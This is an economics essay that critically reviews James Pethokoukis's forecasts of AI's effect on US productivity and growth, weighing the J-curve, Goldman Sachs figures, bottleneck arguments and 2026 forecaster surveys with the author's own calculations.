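The national figures are no longer especially weak. Syverson puts growth in output per hour at about 2.2% a year from mid-2022 into 2026, compared with about 1.5% in the 2010s and nearly 3% between 1995 and 2004. If the extra 0.7 points lasted a decade, GDP per person would be 7% higher than otherwise.

AI is unlikely to have started the rise in productivity growth, which began in mid-2022, some months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when investment in AI was still small. Syverson notes that people had been changing jobs and founding businesses at unusual rates since the pandemic. In early 2025 Austan Goolsbee, president of the Chicago Fed, mentioned both of these and remote work as possible causes. Pethokoukis pointed out in *The Age of AI* that each would lift productivity once and not keep it growing faster. Four years of faster growth therefore make a more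 lasting cause somewhat more plausible, and AI may have sustained the growth after something else started it.

Syverson also checked whether the sectors that adopted AI most had contributed more to the pickup. They had, but the relationship was so weak that it could have been chance. The relationship was more than twice as strong without retail, which improved a lot while using little AI. He warns that dropping an inconvenient sector puts one on "thin statistical ice".

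Economists also disagree about TFP. Fortune (2026) reports that Federal Reserve researchers found little TFP growth since a surge after the pandemic, despite solid gains in labour productivity. More capital per hour worked could explain the difference, and some of that capital may be AI data centres. But Syverson writes that TFP has followed the same pattern as labour productivity. If the Fed researchers are right, the J-curve could explain the weak TFP, but so could the simpler possibility that firms have bought a lot of equipment and have produced little with it using AI.

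The 1990s comparison has a further problem. CSIS thinks the recent figures look nothing like the 1990s boom, when output growth rose from a norm of 3% a year to about 5% between 1995 and 2000, and productivity rose with it. Productivity also jumped after the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09, but then hours worked were falling faster than output. A revision by the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) gives CSIS's view some support. The bureau raised its productivity figures for much of 2024 and 2025 because it had lowered its count of hours worked and left its output estimate unchanged.

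Revisions of this size have already made one estimate look too high. In February 2026 Brynjolfsson estimated that productivity had grown by about 2.7% in 2025. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reported that Brynjolfsson thought the economy was moving into the "harvest phase" of the J-curve. According to The Decoder, he relied partly on GDP growth of 3.7% in the fourth quarter and had co-founded an AI consulting firm. Official figures in Used Car News' *Productivity Increased in Q4* put business output growth in that quarter at only 1.5% and productivity growth for the year at 2.1%.

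By August he was saying that GDP and productivity had yet to move significantly, as the Aspen Economic Strategy Group (2026) records, and was again citing the J-curve. Within six months he had used the J-curve to explain both a boom and the absence of one. He may have been right to change his mind about the data, but a theory that fits both readings so easily needs a stricter test.

### What would count against the J-curve

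Syverson writes that even persistently slow measured growth, despite broad adoption, would not show that AI was having no effect. But uncounted investment can hide only a limited amount of growth, so productivity statistics could still refute the theory.

Firms would have to raise their uncounted investment by 5% of GDP to hide one percentage point of productivity growth a year for five years. In a $28 trillion economy, that is $1.4 trillion a year. If it were all staff time, it would take about three and a half hours of every worker's 40-hour week, assuming labour's share of income is 57% (author's calculation). Surveys of employers could detect retraining and redesign on that scale. If they found far less, the J-curve could explain only a small part of a shortfall.

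Pethokoukis's explanation also can't account for weak data indefinitely, because uncounted investment can't outgrow the rest of the economy for ever. Once it levels off, measured growth should catch up with true growth and then exceed it. Goldman's forecast suggests checking in roughly the mid-2030s. If most firms had adopted AI and finished the main reorganisation by then, and TFP was still growing no faster than in the 2010s, his explanation would be very hard to defend. Early adopters could provide evidence sooner, since firms that reorganised in 2023 should come out of the productivity dip before the rest and produce more per hour than similar firms that waited.

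Studies of particular workplaces avoid the problems of national accounts but have problems of their own. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (Toner-Rodgers, 2024) reported that scientists at a large US company discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents when they used AI. This would have strongly supported the idea of AI as a "super-researcher", but in May 2025 MIT, where Toner-Rodgers had been a doctoral student, announced that it had no confidence in the paper's data, and nobody should now rely on the results.

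Software offers better evidence, because developers adopted AI early and leave detailed records. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on the coding site GitHub and compared those who took up AI tools with similar developers. Autocomplete raised coding activity, measured in saved changes to code, by 40%. The cumulative gain reached 140% with agents that work alongside a programmer and 180% with agents that work alone. But the number of projects rose by only 50%, and releases by 30%. The researchers also found moderately more new apps on four large app marketplaces, but no increase in total use.

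They attribute the shrinking gains to the steps people still do. They estimate from the data an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, so if AI effort became 10% cheaper relative to human effort, developers would raise the ratio of AI to human effort by only about 2.5%. In a standard production formula with that elasticity and equal weights on the two, unlimited AI effort would raise output by just 26% if human effort stayed the same (author's calculation). Firms can gain more than that only by changing what the people do.

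A 30% rise in releases is still large, and total app use is an imperfect measure of value, since people have limited time to spend on their phones and a better app may simply replace a worse one. Even so, a reader who saw only the 180% figure would have badly overestimated how much more software reached the public.

In *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, Pethokoukis (2026) argued in May that a new record for how long a model can work alone would not by itself persuade companies to hand over the work. According to YesPress, he concluded from the coding study in June that the main obstacle had shifted from the models' intelligence to how organisations use them. The study supports that conclusion, but it gives much less support to the idea that statisticians are overlooking a large investment, because unreleased code is an asset only if somebody eventually uses it.

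## Which forecasts Pethokoukis favours

Pethokoukis sorts the forecasters into two camps and wrote in July 2026 that he belongs to the cautious one. Someone who expects AI's economic benefits to arrive slowly can still expect almost any amount of growth in the 2030s.

### The Acela Corridor and San Francisco

In *How fast is transformative AI approaching?* (2026), Pethokoukis describes an "Acela Corridor Consensus", named after the fast train between Washington, New York and Boston. It is the view of people, mostly economists, at the big banks, the Federal Reserve, the Congressional Budget Office and think tanks such as Brookings and his own. They think generative AI is almost certainly an important general-purpose technology and the next stage of the revolution that computers and the internet began, but they see no strong evidence that it will transform life as we know it any time soon.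 People who hold the "San Francisco Consensus" expect superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, "soon-ish, for good or ill".

Pethokoukis says he works inside the Acela group "both geographically and intellectually". To check himself for bias, he constantly looks for evidence that the group is too cautious. He isn't sure that any one piece of evidence settles the matter, but he thinks that together the pieces suggest continuous improvement in AI "with considerable upside potential".

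Looking for evidence that forecasts are too low is a sensible check for someone who works among cautious economists. But Pethokoukis also wrote a book in favour of faster growth, which gives him a reason to prefer forecasts that are too high, and this check does not correct for that. His habit of reporting discouraging studies, such as the Danish one on chatbots and pay, is a better safeguard.

Belonging to the Acela camp doesn't commit Pethokoukis to a particular forecast. The camp includes both the Congressional Budget Office, which expects growth of about 1.8% a year, and Brookings, which published the estimate that AI could raise productivity by 18% in a decade.

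Pethokoukis also uses the San Francisco label loosely. In *The pause before the gale*, a February 2026 post on Faster, Please!, he described a gradual spread of AI over the next five years as "a bridge, not the destination". After that he saw "something closer to" what the San Francisco optimists promise, including productivity and wage gains "at 1990s levels and beyond", quicker drug discovery and AI tutors. But productivity gains at 1990s levels are about what Goldman's 2023 estimate implied, and forecasting them doesn't require a belief in superintelligence.

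He said this hope depends on Morgan Stanley being right that AI's contribution will soon shift from extra capital to faster TFP growth. The bank expected AI to add only 0.41–0.43 percentage points to annual GDP growth in 2026 and 2027, including the productivity benefits. Fortune (2026) reported that Goldman's economists expected AI spending to add a net of only 0.1–0.2 points in 2026, because the United States imports so much of the equipment.

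### The Goldman forecasts he relies on

Pethokoukis turns to Goldman's forecasts most often. In January 2025 the Chinese start-up DeepSeek unsettled chip investors by reporting that it had trained a leading model for $5.6 million. Pethokoukis wrote in *What DeepSeek means for faster AI-driven economic growth* that he had been waiting for Goldman's economists to respond. They had expected AI to start appearing in US productivity statistics in 2027 and to have its largest effect in the early 2030s. They now thought this could happen sooner, because cheaper models would increase competition and speed up the development of applications.

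Pethokoukis agreed, writing that anyone who already thought generative AI would speed up growth should be "at least as confident today, though probably more". He described Goldman's estimate of 1.5 extra percentage points a year as "a productivity doubling, basically", and noted that such forecasts don't assume human-level AI, which would be "a whole other ballgame".

But Goldman's economists had also found that only 6% of companies regularly used AI, and that most were waiting for products they could plug in, not for lower prices. DeepSeek's cheap model would help those companies only if it led someone to build such products.

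In September 2025 he turned to a lower set of Goldman figures in his essay "AI as a 'normal technology' would still be amazing". The phrase "normal technology" comes from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to spread much as earlier technologies did. In the subtitle, Pethokoukis promised "a more prosperous future, even without superintelligence". According to YesPress, he compared Goldman's estimate of US potential growth, 2.1–2.3% a year, with the 1.8% that the Federal Reserve and the Congressional Budget Office expect. The 2.1% is the average for 2025 to 2029 in Goldman Sachs' *What Is the US Economy's Potential Growth Rate?* (2025), and the 2.3% is for the early 2030s, according to the news summary *Tech, AI to speed up US productivity, GDP growth*.

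The time an economy takes to double is ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + growth rate), which gives these results (author's calculation):

| Growth per year | Years to double | Size after ten years, compared with growth of 1.8% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8% | 39 | – |
| 2.1% | 33 | 3% larger |
| 2.3% | 30 | 5% larger |

An extra half a percentage point of growth would make the economy double eight years sooner, which is a large gain for such a small increase. AI would account for only part of that increase, though, because productivity growth had already picked up before firms used much AI.

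Goldman repeated its larger figure in a January 2026 report by Joseph Briggs and Sarah Dong (Fortune, 2026). They kept the bank's earlier estimates of a quarter of work automated and a 15% gain in labour productivity. If firms adopt AI over about ten years, Briggs and Dong expect it to displace 6–7% of jobs but to raise the unemployment rate by only a little over half a percentage point at its peak, or about a million people. In *Don't Expect an AI Job Apocalypse* (2026), Pethokoukis called the report a good example of the Acela Corridor Consensus.

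These figures are consistent if most displaced workers find new jobs within a year. AI would displace about 0.65% of workers a year for ten years. If each took a year to find another job, about 0.65% of workers would be unemployed because of AI at any one time, and if each took two years, the figure would be 1.3% (author's calculation). In Goldman's worst case, which combines faster adoption with more displacement, unemployment rises by 2.4 percentage points, or about four million people.

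Pethokoukis concluded that AI would probably bring "labor-market turbulence — not mass unemployment", along with faster-rising living standards, better cures and quicker scientific progress. "I'll take the trade-off," he wrote. His own forecast contains no number; the 15% figure is Goldman's. He acknowledged the pain of the transition and was open to changes to the safety net, which matter because the people who lose their jobs may not be the ones who gain most.

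Goldman's 15% gain, spread over ten years, would raise productivity growth to almost 3% a year, but the bank's forecast of potential growth puts productivity growth at only 1.7% a year until 2029 and 1.9% in the early 2030s. The likely explanation, as with the bank's 2024 figures, is that adoption will still be incomplete. The 2.1–2.3% is therefore a better guide than the 15% to how fast Goldman expects the economy to grow.

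Goldman Sachs has since emphasised more how long the gains could take. In July 2026, according to Fortune (2026), the bank still expected AI to "meaningfully boost productivity growth over the next decade", but one of its analysts warned that many investors had the timing wrong. She estimated that the gains from personal computers took eight years to become statistically significant. In September, the bank's *Understanding the Macro Impact of AI* (2026) described a "multi-decade structural shift".

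### Why he doubts explosive growth

Goldman assumes in its figures that AI does some tasks within firms. Pethokoukis also argues that far more capable AI would run into economic limits, drawing on two ideas.

The economist William Baumol observed that when some industries become much more productive, spending and workers shift towards those that don't. A string quartet, for example, still needs four players, and their wages have to keep up with wages elsewhere. In Faster, Please! in February 2026, Pethokoukis named health care, education and in-person experiences among these slower-improving sectors, and argued that even spectacular AI gains might therefore produce only moderate growth in overall productivity.

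Suppose half of a country's 100 workers do paperwork, half look after people, and everybody wants the two services in equal amounts. AI then makes paperwork ten times as productive. If workers can change jobs, nine can do the paperwork and 91 can look after people, so the country has 82% more of both services. A second tenfold improvement adds only 9%, because nearly everyone already works in care. If each improvement took a decade, growth would average 6.2% a year in the first decade and 0.9% in the second (author's calculation).

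Baumol's effect is therefore a good reason to doubt that very fast growth would last, but a weaker reason to rule out a burst of it. The size of any burst depends on how much of the economy AI can improve. If paperwork were a tenth of the work instead of half, the first tenfold improvement would raise output by about 10% in total.

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, makes the related argument that most products require many steps, and that the slowest or least reliable one limits the whole. The space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986 because a rubber seal failed, however good its other parts were. Pethokoukis compares the economy to a set of connected pipes, in which the narrowest limits the flow. AI may write code and do research very quickly, but companies would still need power stations and regulatory approval, and people would still have to make decisions.

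Jones quantified the idea in "AI and Our Economic Future", a 2026 article in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. Timothy Taylor, the journal's managing editor, summarises it on his blog, Conversable Economist. Computing power has increased about 100 million times since the early 1970s, but productivity has grown far less. Software is about 2% of the US economy, so even free and unlimited software would raise output only modestly. In one illustrative calculation, AI replaces all cognitive labour, which is half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by just 19%.

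That 19% depends heavily on how well a plentiful input can make up for a scarce one, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution. If AI supplies a share *s* of the inputs without limit and the other inputs stay fixed, a standard formula gives:

output afterwards ÷ output before = (1 − *s*)^(−σ/(1−σ))

where σ is the elasticity, and is less than 1. With *s* at one half, an elasticity of 0.2 gives Jones's 19%, and one of 0.5 gives 100% (author's calculation). The study of GitHub developers estimated 0.25 for AI and human effort in software, close to the value that gives the small gain, but hospitals and building sites may be quite different. The formula also leaves out what the replaced office workers would do next. If many of them became nurses or electricians, output would rise further.

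Pethokoukis also cites Dietrich Vollrath of the University of Houston, who points out that people in richer societies tend to work less. If output per hour grows by 3% a year while hours fall by 1%, GDP grows by only about 2%. This is a reason to expect lower GDP growth, though the slower growth would not be disappointing if people chose the extra leisure.

### What he makes of the San Francisco case

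Pethokoukis has also written a good deal about people who think AI could overcome these limits. In *Thinking machines won't need us. And that's OK* (2025), he introduced a model by Pascual Restrepo of Yale, a frequent co-author of Acemoglu's, in which computers can do all the work that growth requires. Output then grows with the supply of computing power, whatever the number of workers. An employer would pay an accountant no more than the cost of the computing needed to replace her. Labour's share of income would shrink, but people's incomes could still rise in absolute terms. YesPress gives possible growth of 10–15% a year if AI also speeds up discovery. Pethokoukis called this "basically a good news story", but granted that human-level AI may not be possible "this century or ever".

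Later that month he interviewed Tom Davidson, whose 2021 report set the 30% threshold for explosive growth. Davidson described a loop in which AI systems improve the algorithms behind AI, and the better systems then improve them further. Because the loop can run on existing chips, it doesn't have to wait for new factories. Davidson saw about an even chance that AI will fully automate the work of an AI lab within a decade. Explosive growth would also require the systems to build and run things outside the lab, and he acknowledged obstacles to that, such as public opposition.

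80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* adds that other feedback loops could greatly speed up change over five to 20 years, even without superintelligence. Anson Ho and Andrei Potlogea, whom Pethokoukis interviewed in August 2025, dispute the bottleneck argument more directly. They think the Baumol effect and labour market frictions are weaker than economists assume, and that economists pay too much attention to what current models can't do. A weak link stops limiting growth once a machine can do that step, so if robots learned to care for patients, care would no longer hold back growth in the example with 100 workers.

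By May 2026 Pethokoukis thought AI's role in its own development had grown enough to take seriously. The subtitle of *Are we just 18 months away from everything changing?* (2026) says the evidence for recursive self-improvement is real and adds, "So are the bottlenecks". YesPress lists some of that evidence, including a coding benchmark on which scores rose from 2% to nearly perfect in a year. It also gives his counterexample, AlphaFold, which transformed protein structure prediction while drug development remained slow. That is a fair warning about how long discoveries take to reach patients, but AlphaFold automated only one step of the process, and Davidson asks what happens when AI can do nearly all of them.

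In August he considered another possible brake, a deliberate slowdown in AI development. More than a thousand people in the industry had signed a letter asking Washington to help pace development, and forecasters on Metaculus and Kalshi kept moving their dates for human-level AI later despite what he called a "flood of rapid-progress news". He suggested in *FP! Week In Review #43* (2026) that the forecasters might already expect a slowdown. He said he favoured continued progress. On 11 August, in *Yes, conservatives can support advanced AI* (2026), he strongly rejected the idea that conservatives should oppose advances in AI.

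### Economists' forecasts in 2026

Pethokoukis found support for his middle position in a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict. In *How to give a commencement speech about AI without getting booed*, posted in May 2026, he reported that economists and AI professionals both gave odds of about 47% to "moderate progress", in which AI automates substantial work but falls well short of dominating human thought. Their forecasts of annual US GDP growth were:

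| Scenario | Economists | AI professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate progress, around 2030 | About 2.5% | About 3% |
| Moderate progress, around 2050 | About 2.8% | Nearly 4% |
| Rapid progress, long run | About 3.5% | Just over 5% |

He described the survey as covering more than 500 people, but that total includes members of the public. The expert groups consisted of 69 economists and 52 AI specialists, according to Wilkins (2026) in *Economists Starting to Admit They May Have Been Wrong About AI*.

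Morningstar's *AI Isn't the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* reports that the economists gave moderate or rapid progress by 2030 a combined probability of 61%, which leaves about 14% for rapid progress alone. When they forecast growth without assuming a scenario, their figures were barely above recent trends. They cited reasons including slow adoption, energy constraints and an ageing population. Most of them therefore expected substantial AI progress but little change in GDP growth, which is close to Pethokoukis's view. Their agreement with him is only moderately reassuring, because they relied on the same history of electricity and computers.

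Pethokoukis played down the rapid scenario by noting that growth of 5% "isn't unprecedented", since the US economy averaged 4% in the late 1990s. But that period lasted five years, and the survey asked about the long run. Twenty years of growth at 5% would make the economy 2.7 times its starting size, compared with 1.5 times at 2%. He was more convincing about growth of 30%. He cited a calculation by Benjamin Jones of Northwestern University that such growth would make society a thousand times richer in 25 years (the exact figure is about 700). It is hard to imagine workers retraining or voters staying calm at that pace.

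He also left out the survey's bleakest result. According to Nonrival (2026), the experts expected that under rapid progress the share of adults working or looking for work would fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, and they attributed about half of the fall, or roughly ten million jobs, to AI. Some of those people might choose the leisure that Vollrath describes, but others would give up on finding work, and the GDP figures don't separate the two groups.

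Acemoglu's forecast remains well below all of these. In June 2026 he still expected AI to raise TFP by about 0.55% and GDP by 1–1.5% over ten years, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse*. But for the mid-2030s, he is closer to Goldman, Pethokoukis's preferred forecaster, than Goldman's best-known figure of 15% suggests. Goldman's potential growth figures would make the economy only 3–5% larger after ten years than annual growth of 1.8% would, and AI accounts for just part of that difference.

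Acemoglu and Pethokoukis doubt large gains for different reasons. Acemoglu said very large productivity gains from automation would need "something close to AGI", AI that can match people at most tasks, and he doubts that it is near. The bottlenecks Pethokoukis describes would slow growth even if AGI arrived. Faster progress in AI would therefore be strong evidence against Acemoglu's forecast but weaker evidence against Pethokoukis's, which depends more on hospitals, power grids and regulators.

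Acemoglu is gloomier than Goldman about jobs. He told the journalist Benjamin Guggenheim that AI would probably displace 10% of jobs within a decade (Guggenheim 2026, *AI's Economic Reckoning*), compared with Goldman's 6–7%. That is hard to reconcile with his estimate that firms will profitably automate only about 5% of tasks. If AI took over 10% of tasks at the average cost saving in his 2024 paper, 14.4%, TFP would rise by 1.4%, more than twice his forecast of 0.55%. To match his forecast, the saving would have to be only 5.5% (author's calculation). This is a rough check, because jobs and tasks are different units. But Acemoglu thinks firms can replace workers with machines that are barely cheaper, in which case people lose their jobs and output rises little. If he is right, Americans would face more disruption than Goldman expects for about a tenth of the gain, and Pethokoukis's trade-off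 would be a poor one.
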